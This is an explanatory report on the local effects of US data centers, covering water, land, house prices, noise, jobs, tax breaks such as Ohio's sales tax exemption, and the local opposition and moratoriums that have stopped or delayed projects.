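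QTS used 30 million gallons of water over about 15 months, according to TechRadar's *One of the biggest data center projects in the US*. That is about 65,000 gallons a day, or 0.4% of the 17.3 million gallons the county produces daily. QTS said the water went to construction rather than cooling. The county is permitted to produce another 5.5 million gallons a day, so it was not close to running out.

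This case gives some support to the NRSC's view that perceptions were the problem. An average of 65,000 gallons a day is unlikely to have lowered the pressure across a whole subdivision, although a construction crew drawing water in bursts from a nearby main might have lowered it briefly. The residents' suspicion was still reasonable, because the county had failed to bill QTS for water and discovered this only after they complained. QTS was then the county's second-largest water user, after the City of Fayetteville, which resells water to its residents. A county official said in The Citizen's *Behind Fayette's QTS Water Controversy* that QTS would not be among the ten largest users once it finished building.

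Some complaints are about water quality rather than quantity. In September 2026, homeowners near a Meta data center in Newton County sued the company, alleging that the center's construction had tainted their water (Jackson and Hansen, 2026, *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water*). If builders did damage the wells or pipes of a few houses, estimates of water use would not show it, because they cover only volume.

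### What companies and utilities withhold

Seven of the world's 20 largest data center operators publish no figure for water use per kilowatt-hour, according to Koomey in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*. The other 13 are hard to compare because some report withdrawal, some report consumption and some don't specify. They almost never say how much of the water is treated wastewater, which puts less strain on drinking supplies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported the lowest figure, followed by Meta. AWS paid for the research, though Koomey says the authors had full control over it.

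All of these figures are averages across a company's data centers, so a town can't use them to judge the one nearby. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that companies rarely disclose the water used to generate their electricity. Many data centers belong to banks, hospitals and other organizations outside the technology industry. Masanet cites an estimate of 13,000 midsize data centers, which may never report anything.

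A local utility knows what each customer uses, but its contract with a data center may limit what it can disclose, according to the Congressional Research Service. Utilities don't generally publish their rates for such customers either, so residents often cannot tell whether a data center gets a bulk discount. *Answering your questions about data centers and water* (Trygve M., 2026), on the statistics site USAFacts, explains that the federal government collects a little information and local governments have some on individual projects, but nobody has compiled it.

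Secrecy makes the companies' reassurances harder to believe. A developer whose design uses little water could show it by publishing monthly readings, including use on the peak day. Bills in both houses of Congress would require data centers of 25 MW or more to report how much water they use each month and where it comes from. The bills were still in committee at the end of July.

### How much land

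Site sizes vary widely. The QTS campus in Fayette County covers 615 acres, almost a square mile. According to Bisnow's *Reports Find Data Centers Don't Lower Nearby Home Prices, Despite Widespread Concern*, a 250-megawatt project in Indiana occupies 130 acres. At that density, about half an acre per megawatt, the 8-gigawatt Ports Pike project in southern Ohio would need about 4,000 acres, though it could fit on less if its computers are packed more tightly.

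There appears to be no national count of the farmland that data centers have replaced. As a generous upper limit, if each of the roughly 3,000 projects under development took 615 acres, all of it farmland, the total would be 1.8 million acres. That is 0.2% of the about 880 million acres of farmland counted in the 2022 Census of Agriculture. As with water, the national share is a poor guide to the effect on a township where one project takes several neighboring farms. Such local losses may be why pressure to give up farmland or public land ranked second among the 11 worries that Blue Rose Research tested.

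Developers have been moving to less populated areas. The typical large data center that opened in 2026 had 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017, according to Realtor.com figures in Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate*. The households near new sites are now more likely to have chosen the countryside for its quiet. The new sites are also mostly in ZIP codes where household income is below the national median, whereas those from 2020 to 2023 tended to be in richer ones.

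Data centers can replace homes as well as fields. Near Chicago, a developer bought a subdivision of 55 houses for nearly $1 million each and demolished it to build three data centers, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America's Land*.

### House prices nearby

Neighbors often fear that a data center will lower the value of their homes. Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they compared different things.

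| Study | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| George Mason University | Northern Virginia homes nearer to and farther from data centers, 2023 | Higher prices nearer |
| Liu | Homes within 1.5 miles and homes 5 to 10 miles away, Virginia and Texas | No average effect; 1.3% to 1.8% lower near mid-size and large sites |
| Nationwide study of hyperscale sites | Homes near new hyperscale data centers | 6.8% lower, fading beyond 14 kilometers |
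| Brookings | Counties with and without a large data center | 2% to 5% higher |

*Findings on data centers and house prices*

The George Mason study, described in the Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025), is the weakest evidence about cause and effect. Data center developers and home buyers both like places with good roads, reliable utilities and nearby jobs. The researchers adjusted for some other influences, such as the distance to Dulles airport, but could not adjust for everything that attracts both groups. One of the researchers, Keith Waters, also noted that many of the data centers are in places most people are unaware of.

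*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), a Princeton thesis, used a better method. It compares how house prices changed after a data center was finished with how they changed over the same period a few miles away, so lasting advantages of a location cancel out. Small data centers made no detectable difference. A larger one would reduce the price of a nearby $400,000 house by $5,200 to $7,200. Rents near the larger sites fell by a similar percentage.

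The 6.8% figure comes from a study summarized in The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026). It is much higher than Liu's estimate, perhaps because it covers only hyperscale sites. If the effect of those sites extends 14 kilometers (nearly 9 miles), many of Liu's comparison homes were also affected, which would make Liu's estimate for the largest sites too low.

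A data center could raise house prices slightly across a county while lowering them for homes within sight or earshot of it. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* covers whole counties, where a data center can bring jobs and buyers. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) also found sustained increases in county house prices, along with rising withdrawals by public water systems. A county average would hide any losses among homeowners near the site.

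Most of these studies rely on data centers that opened before the largest AI campuses. The National Association of Realtors found "no single data center effect", according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing* (2026), and 92% of US counties have no data center to study. Developers can therefore honestly say that research has found no general fall in house prices, but not that a hyperscale campus will leave the nearest homes unaffected.

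### Noise

Cooling fans, refrigeration machines and generators make noise, and some run day and night. Virginia's legislative auditor found that persistent noise had caused problems at some sites near homes, The Close reports. Published measurements are scarce, but some exist for the QTS campus in Fayetteville.

After months of complaints, the city manager, Ray Gibson, measured 45 to 47 decibels on a nearby trail on November 2, 2026, according to *QTS's Neighbors Make Noise Complaints to the City* (White-Stevens, 2026). That is quieter than ordinary conversation, at around 60 decibels, but Gibson wrote that a constant hum, which sounded to him like a generator, was "quite annoying to say the least".

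A data center could meet a decibel limit and still keep people awake, because a decibel reading can miss much of what bothers them. It measures loudness over a short time, so it does not distinguish a passing truck from a constant hum. Sound meters are also usually set to discount low-pitched noise, which passes through walls more easily than high-pitched noise. One neighbor of a data center reported hearing it indoors with every window and door closed.

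QTS shut off several generators that it didn't need for lighting the site, and some neighbors noticed an improvement. On December 2 the city acknowledged that the noise had returned. Some of it comes from construction, including blasting and early-morning concrete pours, and should end. But another neighbor described a round-the-clock noise, like a vacuum cleaner, from a finished building. Officials agreed with the neighbors about the noise, although fears about water on the same campus had exceeded the actual use.

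### Generators and gas turbines

Data centers keep backup generators, most of them diesel, for power failures. Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Each generator normally runs for only a few hours a year, for tests and emergencies, but a large campus may have dozens of them. Permits usually state the most an operator may emit, which can be far more than its actual emissions in a normal year.

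Gas turbines that supply a data center's main power may run all the time. Han and colleagues note that developers increasingly build gas-fired plants on site when the grid cannot serve them quickly enough. The condition Republicans favor, that companies provide their own power, could encourage more of these plants and bring their exhaust and noise closer to the data centers' neighbors.

The best-known estimate of health damage doesn't measure either source. Nicholas Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, analyzed about 2,800 data centers and put their environmental and health costs at $25 billion. In April, Fortune (2026) presented this figure as being about the health of Americans who live near data centers. According to Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, it covers carbon emissions and local air pollution from the electricity that data centers use, with 30% of the cost in Texas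 and Virginia. Much of that pollution comes from power plants that may be far from the data centers, and carbon emissions do the same harm wherever they occur.

To measure how a data center affects the air its neighbors breathe, researchers would need to place air monitors around the site before it opened and keep them running through generator tests and hot afternoons. They would also need the operator's log of when each engine ran, since traffic and other industry emit the same pollutants. The Data Center Transparency Act, a House bill, would require federal reports on how data centers affect air and water quality. The House referred it to a committee in January 2026, and it was still there at the end of July.

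## Jobs, tax revenue and tax breaks

The NRSC urged AI companies to explain why a community should want a data center. When they do, they usually point to jobs and tax revenue.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Building a data center takes far more people than running one. Meta expects its Hyperion project in Louisiana to employ more than 5,000 skilled workers at the peak of construction and more than 500 people once it is finished, according to Fortune (2026). *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright) reports that a finished Meta site in Nebraska had over 1,300 construction jobs at its peak and has created over 300 permanent ones. Microsoft planned to employ 30 people at a $420 million data center in New Albany, Ohio, according to Ferenchik (2024).

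In the University of Michigan brief *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?*, Nguyen and Green (2025) argue that the construction jobs are short-lived and that the few permanent ones are typically low-paid work such as security and cleaning, often done by contractors. They wrote the brief with an environmental justice group and relied mostly on earlier reporting. Ohio's records provide more direct evidence because cities there grant tax abatements in return for promised jobs, and local councils review the results every year.

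| Employer | Jobs promised | Jobs recorded | Annual payroll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discover, New Albany | 162 | 156 | $15.5 million |
| Nationwide, later STACK, New Albany | 40 | 24 | $1.3 million |
| Amazon, Hilliard | Fewer than 122 | 122 | Over $12 million |
| Amazon, all of Ohio | About 200 | About 1,000 | |

*Permanent jobs at Ohio data centers; the first three rows are for 2020*

The New Albany figures come from the New Albany Tax Incentive Review Council (2021), and the Hilliard figures come from the Franklin County Auditor's *Tax Incentive Review Council Annual Meeting* (2022). The statewide promise is inferred from *JobsOhio Testimony* (Cooper, 2026), which says Amazon exceeded its original hiring commitment about fivefold. JobsOhio, the state's private development corporation, helped bring Amazon to Ohio.

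These records support the Michigan brief on the number of jobs but not on pay. The Discover site and Amazon's Hilliard site each paid about $100,000 per job, and the former Nationwide site paid about $53,000. The counts may leave out contractors, who could earn much less. The Discover and Nationwide buildings predate the AI boom and served a credit card company and an insurer, so they may not be representative of hyperscale sites.

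Most of these employers kept or nearly kept their promises, but the promises were small. Texas has had more trouble getting companies to comply. By July 2026, the state had audited 20 of the 138 data centers in its tax break program and found six in breach, at least four of them for creating too few jobs, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Those companies have to repay the sales tax.

A study commissioned by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce put the totals much higher, at 17,300 permanent jobs and 19,400 construction jobs at Ohio data centers in 2024, according to the news site Signal Ohio. That is an average of 97 permanent jobs at each of the study's 179 data centers. But companies other than Amazon pledged an average of about 30 per site, according to state data obtained by Signal Ohio, and Amazon, the largest builder, has about 1,000 jobs in the whole state. The chamber's total may include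 people who work in data processing elsewhere.

Suppliers can create more jobs than the data centers themselves. Cooper reports that Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, is spending $50 million on an expansion that could create up to 730 jobs in Ohio, most of them in Ironton, a small city on the Ohio River. But Vertiv sells to data centers in more than 130 countries, so Ohio could have many of these jobs without hosting data centers.

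### The effect on a county's employment

A new data center can fill its jobs with people who already worked nearby, so its payroll doesn't show how many jobs the county gained. Brookings compared places that got a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. It found that a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs and that wages didn't change. Hicks's *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* found about 195 extra building-construction jobs per opening in Texas counties, but no detectable net gain across the information industry.

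Other researchers found larger effects. Alvarez and colleagues found higher wages and lasting gains in total employment. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) also found that rural economies barely benefited. A 4% gain in a county with 50,000 workers would be 2,000 jobs, at least ten times the Brookings estimate.

Part of the gap comes from which industries the researchers counted. The Brookings estimate covers data processing and telecommunications, while Alvarez and colleagues counted every industry, including construction and restaurants. Developers also tend to choose counties that are already growing, and each team corrected for this differently. The rural result matters most for the current disputes, because developers have been moving to less populated areas.

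### What host communities collect

Local tax revenue is a better reason to want a data center than permanent jobs. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, taxes the machinery and equipment that businesses own. The county expected this tax to raise nearly $800 million in fiscal year 2026 (Bryden, 2026, *Testimony to the Select Committee on Data Centers*). That is about $1,800 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents. Other businesses pay the tax too, but data centers probably pay most of it, because they are full of expensive computers that their owners keep replacing.

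A community can still collect a lot of property tax from a data center after granting it a tax break. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a representative complex near Atlanta, with three buildings worth more than $2 billion in total. Its local property tax bill would be $33.6 million a year, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million and collect about $27.7 million.

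Ohio communities cannot expect nearly as much tax revenue, because the state has no local property tax on machinery and equipment. They can tax the land and the building, but they usually waive most or all of the building tax.

| Project | Property tax abatement | What the community still receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, New Albany | 100% for 15 years, then 75% for 15 | At least $352,000 a year for the city |
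| Amazon, Marysville | 100% for 30 years | $1.04 million a year |
| Amazon, Hilliard | 100% for 15 years | Investment in infrastructure |
| Google, Columbus | 100% for 15 years | A $100,000 grant to a school district, and internships |
| Prologis, Trenton | 75% for 15 years | About $1.3 million a year, $824,000 of it for schools |

*Abatements for Ohio data centers, with the main payments or benefits; land taxes and employees' income taxes are extra*

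WOSU (2023) reported the terms in New Albany, where Amazon planned to invest $3.5 billion. WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026) reported the terms in Trenton, and the other three sets of terms are from the *Marysville Data Center Presentation* (2026). Amazon's guaranteed payment to New Albany is about 0.01% of its planned investment, though it rises over time. The Georgia complex would pay about 1.4% of its value every year.

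New Albany argues that its data centers still pay their way. According to the City of New Albany's *City Finances*, the city sets a minimum annual payment based on the revenue an office or factory of similar size would generate through its payroll. If a data center's taxes and charges fall short, the company pays the difference in cash. Data center projects also paid about $10 million in community development charges for 2024. These charges help repay loans for roads and other infrastructure and pay for parks. The city also highlights a figure of $178 million for a single company, but this is the payroll that would produce the same revenue at the city's 2% income tax, so the city's actual revenue from the company was about $3.6 million.

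Schools can gain revenue even when a building is exempt, because developers pay high prices for farmland, which raises its taxable value. The City of New Albany's *Our Community* says this has increased revenue for all three of the city's school districts. In Oregon, however, many of the districts where the big technology companies' data centers multiplied fastest also lost the most property tax revenue, according to Philomath News.

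### The cost of sales tax exemptions

States give up much more through the sales tax. The computers in a data center can wear out in as little as three years, and a company could spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment for a $5 billion site, according to the Tax Foundation, a think tank cited in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). At Ohio's 5.75% rate, exempting $1 billion in purchases costs the state $57.5 million, and the state loses revenue again whenever the company buys new equipment.

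Good Jobs First tracks subsidies and wants to end these exemptions. In April 2025 it estimated that ten states were giving up about $3.1 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Losses From Data Center Tax Breaks Top $3 Billion Annually* (2025). It has since found that at least 14 states don't disclose their losses, Hong reports. The group also estimates that a single Amazon site in Indiana will receive $8.2 billion in tax breaks over several decades.

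The national estimate is already out of date. Virginia alone gave up $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 16 times early projections, according to Bloomberg Government. At a Texas Senate hearing in July 2026, the state comptroller's office estimated the state's loss at about $3.3 billion, Warner and Thornton (2026) report. That figure probably covers two years, because the state had earlier forecast a two-year loss of $3.2 billion. When Texas created the exemption in 2013, officials expected "no significant fiscal impact."

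Ohio's forecast was just as poor. The state's tax officials expected its data center tax exemption to cost $136 million in 2025, but it cost $1.57 billion, more than 11 times as much. The exemption had cost the state $555 million in 2024, according to CBS News, and counties and transit agencies lost another $167 million that year. The underestimate gives the public a factual reason for concern about the exemption, though the NRSC blamed the industry's troubles on public perceptions.

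Fortune (2026) reported that Governor DeWine defended the exemption by pointing to roughly $37 billion of data center investment in 2024 and 2025. The revenue Ohio lost to the exemption in those two years, divided by the 5.75% tax rate, also comes to $37 billion, so his figure may be the value of the purchases that the state did not tax. Much of that money would have gone to companies that make chips and servers elsewhere.

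Walczak (2026), in *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, objects to calling these sums losses. A sales tax is supposed to fall on consumers. If a state also taxes the machines that businesses use to produce things, part of that tax is hidden in prices, and customers pay sales tax on top of it. For this reason, 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. Walczak sees a server as the same kind of equipment. This is a good argument against singling out data centers, but states still go without the revenue they had planned to collect.

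### DeWine's pause

On May 27, 2026, days after Signal Ohio reported the $1.6 billion loss, DeWine told the state's Tax Credit Authority to stop considering new exemption requests after its June 1 meeting. The pause was to last while a legislative committee studied data centers, according to Signal Ohio. A year earlier, he had vetoed the legislature's attempt to end the exemption, according to Argus' *Ohio governor pauses data center tax breaks* (2026). The state chamber of commerce and labor unions warned that the pause could send investment to other states.

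The pause has little effect on the largest companies. Between 2014 and 2018, under DeWine's predecessor, John Kasich, Ohio signed agreements that exempt Amazon, Google and Meta from sales tax on equipment for any data center they build in the state. Each exemption can last 40 years if the company invests $8 billion, according to *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026), a cleveland.com article. The agreements require much smaller annual payrolls, from $1.5 million for Amazon to $4 million for Meta. The three companies account for about three-quarters of Ohio's data center development. Husted became lieutenant governor in 2019, after the state had signed all three agreements.

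Each agreement is worth $600 million or more, according to state documents. The cleveland.com article calls this an annual figure, but Signal Ohio describes it as a total over 40 years. The 40-year total is more likely, since state and local sales tax of about 7.5% on the required $8 billion investment would come to $600 million. However, the agreements have no cap, and Amazon has already spent far more than $8 billion building data centers in Ohio.

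Most legislators learned of these agreements only in June, while working on a bill to halve future exemptions. The bill then stalled, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Every Texan (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the Texas exemption, reported that legislators in 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to end or limit such exemptions, and that six had passed by late July.

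### Would the data centers have come anyway?

If a state waives $50 million in tax for a company that would have built there anyway, it loses $50 million. If the company would otherwise have gone to another state, the waiver costs nothing, because the state would never have collected the money. The state also gains whatever other taxes the project pays.

University of Georgia researchers estimated in an evaluation for the state auditor that 70% of the state's data centers would exist without the exemption. Georgia gave up $474 million in tax revenue in fiscal year 2025, and by that estimate it would have collected about $332 million of this without the exemption. The data centers that the exemption attracted brought in $41.5 million in state taxes, so the state was about $290 million worse off. The state would have broken even only if the exemption had attracted about 77% of the data centers,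 rather than 30%. This calculation leaves out local property taxes, which would improve the result for the public as a whole.

The evaluation also puts the cost per job at $42,646, but this counts 8,505 construction jobs as well as 1,641 operations jobs. If only the operations jobs are counted, the cost is about $264,000 per job for a single year.

The Ohio chamber's study reached the opposite conclusion. It found that data centers generated $5.2 billion in taxes from 2017 to 2024 and received $2.5 billion in incentives, and it predicted that ending the sales tax exemption would reduce tax collections by $500 million over five years. Comparing the two totals treats every data center in Ohio as a result of the incentives, although some may have come without them. The totals also exclude 2025, when the sales tax exemption alone cost $1.57 billion.

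Evidence is mixed on whether tax breaks affect where companies build data centers. Nguyen and Green quote a Microsoft executive who could not think of a single location "decided on a set of tax incentives". Brookings found that state incentives equaled about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, where power, land and fiber-optic cables mattered more. In counties where landlords rent data center space to smaller users, the figure was 62%, so incentives may well decide where those data centers go. Walczak points out that Virginia was losing projects to North Carolina and other states before it introduced its own tax exemption. Tax breaks can plausibly decide between two similar sites, but they are unlikely to bring a hyperscale data center to a place without enough power.

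### One data center in New Albany

The former Nationwide data center shows how the cost per job works out at a single site. New Albany waived 65% of the property tax on the building for 15 years, from 2013 to 2027. The owner had invested $100 million in the property. Abated buildings elsewhere in the county would owe between about 2.5% of their appraised value a year in Columbus and 3.2% in Hilliard, according to figures in the Hilliard records and the Franklin County Auditor's *Tax Incentive Review Council Report 2025* (2025). At 3%, and if the appraisal matched the investment, the results are:

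- The abatement is worth $1.95 million a year, or about $29 million over 15 years.
- The owner still pays $1.05 million a year in property tax on the building.
- With the 24 permanent jobs recorded in 2020, the abatement costs $1.2 million per job.
- With the 40 jobs originally promised, it would cost about $730,000 per job.

The 2020 job count was unusually low because Nationwide had just sold the building. Payroll was nearly three times as high in 2018, which at the same average pay would mean about 67 jobs, at roughly $440,000 each. If Nationwide would have built elsewhere without the abatement, local governments gave up nothing and gained $1.05 million a year.

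New Albany's 2% income tax on the 2020 payroll would have raised about $25,000. The city's current formula addresses this low revenue by guaranteeing a minimum payment no matter how few people a data center employs.

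## Local opposition to projects

From 2024 to 2026, local officials rejected a growing number of proposed data centers under pressure from residents. Many developers withdrew their proposals before officials could vote.

Three organizations publish widely quoted counts of affected projects. Data Center Watch, maintained by an analyst at the company 10a Labs, records projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the news outlet Heatmap, and Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, both count projects canceled after local opposition.

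| Tracker | Period | Projects | Announced value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data Center Watch, blocked or delayed | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| | January–March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap, canceled | 2024 | 6 | |
| | 2025 | At least 25 | Under $130 billion |
| | January–September 2026 | | At least $260 billion |
| Relae, canceled | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

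*Data center projects stopped or delayed amid local opposition*

Fortune (2026) reported the first Data Center Watch total. The next two come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap's yearly counts come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), and its dollar figures come from its own *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Relae's figures come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

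Opposition stopped more projects in 2026 than in 2025, but the increase was uneven. Data Center Watch recorded 40% fewer such projects in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, compared with seven in the same months of 2025.

Opposition groups also multiplied. Data Center Watch counted 142 in its first report, which covered research up to March 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, when the groups spanned 49 states. Some of the growth since the first report reflects a wider search, because that report covered only 28 states. It also included groups that opposed new power plants or wanted higher taxes on data centers, so not every group was trying to block a data center.

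Organized local opposition to data centers had reached almost every state by March 2026, months before the NRSC warned in August that the campaign against them would spread far beyond Ohio.

### Deciding why a project stopped

Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and delayed when its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, warns that blaming opposition alone would be too simple, because power supply, regulation and market conditions also hold projects up.

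Relae's rules for counting projects are stricter than Heatmap's. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) lists 46 projects that failed to advance between January 2024 and May 2026. It includes a project only if opposition directly led to a denial, a political reversal or a stall, which excludes projects that failed for other reasons, such as trouble connecting to the grid. It also covers only data centers of at least 100 MW or ones that the developer described as serving AI, which may help explain why Relae's total for the third quarter of 2026 is half of Heatmap's.

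In 20 of the 46 cases, the developer withdrew before a formal vote, and another 14 projects had only stalled. A developer who withdraws may blame local opposition, or may have failed to find a tenant without saying so. Someone at the tracker has to judge which reason mattered.

The trackers can disagree about why a project was withdrawn, even in a well-known case. In the spring of 2024, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project near Goodyear and Buckeye, two cities west of Phoenix. Data Center Watch attributes the withdrawal to residents who pressed the authorities to refuse a rezoning. Gutierrez found almost no public testimony and gives much of the credit to the two cities' professional planners, who wrote formal letters of opposition, although a citizens' coalition was also growing.

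A data center campus planned for Oracle's use in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how several causes can combine to delay a project. The campus would need its own gas supply. The state environment department postponed its review of the gas turbines after receiving about 7,155 public comments. The state land office refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and staff at the federal regulator objected that a historic preservation review was missing. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, expect the site to get power in 2029, although Oracle had told investors it would deliver in the first half of 2027. Opponents slowed each step, but the missing pipeline might have delayed the project even without them.

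The separate trackers' totals are also less independent than they look. Gutierrez cites Heatmap's reporting and gives the same counts, six for 2024 and 25 for 2025. Gutierrez then adds "more than 20" cancellations for early 2026, which brings the total above 50, although Relae's own list has 46 projects.

### What the dollar figures measure

An announced value is what a developer says a project will cost, which can include computers bought over many years. It overstates the loss from a cancellation when the developer builds elsewhere. If a company proposes the same $2 billion data center to three towns and only the third accepts, a tracker could record $4 billion in cancellations even though the country still gets the data center.

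Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona that made up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch listed as blocked in its first report. A few months later, in August 2024, Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal at a nearby location as a separate project, so the second announcement did not reduce the blocked total.

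Many canceled projects might never have been built even without local opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a 5-gigawatt "Data City" whose developer had little on its website except a contact button. By April 2026, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to consider connecting more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads, mostly data centers, although the state's demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 gigawatts of those requests as phantom demand.

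Other gaps in the figures lead to undercounting. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, according to Heatmap. Relae values an Amazon project in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million, which is the price of the land alone.

Construction data give a better idea of the national effect of local opposition so far. *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* (Downing, 2026) reports that this spending, which excludes the servers inside, rose 73% in a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues' forecast of what the largest technology companies would build themselves in 2026 changed by only about 1% in the six months to June. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them.

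These data don't rule out harm to the industry from local opposition, because a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A rezoning refused in 2026 would mostly reduce construction in 2028 or later. Heatmap estimates that projects worth roughly $1 trillion now face sustained or meaningful opposition.

### Local moratoriums

A local government can also impose a moratorium, a temporary ban on approving or building data centers, to stop projects before anyone proposes them. Counties had already used moratoriums against wind farms, solar farms and battery storage. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys these alongside moratoriums on data centers.

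Counts of local measures against data centers vary with what each tracker includes. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) counts temporary and permanent bans since 2023, most of them adopted in 2026 and concentrated in the Midwest and South. The newsletter Interconnected counts only active moratoriums, and listed 55 in April 2026 and 183 later in the year. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (CalMatters, 2026) found at least 26 proposed or adopted resolutions, moratoriums or bans in California since June.

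By early August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several governments that acted before a specific project arrived, including Cleveland, where the city council approved a pause on new standalone data centers.

Officials usually say they need a pause to study water and power supplies and write rules. The law firm Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026) calls such measures regulatory "time-outs" rather than bans. They can last longer than planned. In Edmond, Oklahoma, the city council voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend an existing moratorium until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Some governments refuse to impose a pause, including Hood County, Texas, where commissioners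 rejected one twice.

Local moratoriums on data centers have delayed few projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an October audit in which SemiAnalysis checked each project in the affected areas. It found that 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned there (11%) were likely to be late. The other projects were outside the moratorium boundaries, already had their permits, or didn't need them until the moratorium ended. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

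The location of the bans partly explains their limited measured effect. Most are in metro areas, while more of the new facilities are heading for rural areas (Tilton, 2026). Four Indiana counties that adopted moratoriums had no data centers at all, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. The full effect could be larger, however, because an audit of known projects cannot detect a developer who saw a moratorium and never made a proposal.

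### State moratoriums

State legislators introduced moratorium bills in 14 states in the first quarter of 2026, with sponsors from both parties. Georgia's bill would have barred local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). It had not advanced beyond introduction by June 8.

Maine came closest to passing a statewide moratorium. Both houses of its legislature approved L.D. 307, which would have stopped new data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027 and set up a council to study their effects. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. SemiAnalysis counted less than 5 MW of planned capacity in Maine, so the ban would have had little immediate effect, but it would have set a precedent for states where companies wanted to build much more.

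In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, Axios reported. Texas, where far more construction was planned, later imposed its own pause. SemiAnalysis left the Texas pause out of its audit, so the 2.3 gigawatt figure covers only local moratoriums.

### Peculiar and Indianapolis

Most disputes concern a single proposal. In Peculiar, Missouri, a small city south of Kansas City, Diode Ventures wanted to build a $1.5 billion data center for a company it did not name. The city had signed a nondisclosure agreement with both companies. In April 2024, the Board of Aldermen approved the rezoning 6–0.

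Residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data in Peculiar. They objected to the data center's appearance and noise and feared it would lower their home values. In August the aldermen sent the proposal back for reconsideration, and in October they voted unanimously to remove data centers from the permitted uses in the city's zoning code, which ended the project. Gutierrez attributes the reversal mainly to the nondisclosure agreement, which seems plausible because the same board had found nothing wrong with the project six months earlier.

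In Franklin Township, a semi-rural part of Indianapolis, Google operated through a shell company called Deep Meadow Ventures for nearly six months. A resident's public records request prompted Farrah Anderson, a reporter at the public broadcaster WFYI, to investigate. On July 1, 2025, Anderson identified Google as the company behind the roughly $1 billion project.

Opponents from both parties objected to the secrecy, the loss of farmland and the demand for water and energy. A crowd shouted "Sellouts!" when a city commission voted in August. In September, Google withdrew its rezoning request minutes before the City-County Council was due to decide. Trackers count the project as canceled, but Google could apply again after three months. If the council had refused the request, Google would have had to wait a year.

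### Two disputes in Virginia

Virginia has 11 of the 46 projects in Relae's list, more than any other state. Opponents there have had more time to organize because Northern Virginia has hosted data centers for years.

In February 2023, Warrenton's town council approved an Amazon data center 4–3, although its planning commission had recommended against it. Opponents said the data center would be too close to homes and a school and would spoil the area's rural character. They also complained about secrecy, and their lawyer sued for the release of public records. The actor Robert Duvall spoke against the project at the hearing.

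In November 2024, voters removed the council members who had supported Amazon. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled that the permit had been illegal. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, had recalled two port officials over a $100 million data center, and the new board canceled it a month later. A data center can decide who wins a local office, but local officials have the power to approve or refuse the project, which a US senator does not.

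The dispute in Pittsylvania County, in southern Virginia, was mainly about a power plant. Balico, the developer, proposed a hyperscale data center and a 3,500 MW gas plant that would have been the second largest in the country. County economic development staff discussed the project with Balico in closed sessions for months before the company filed anything publicly.

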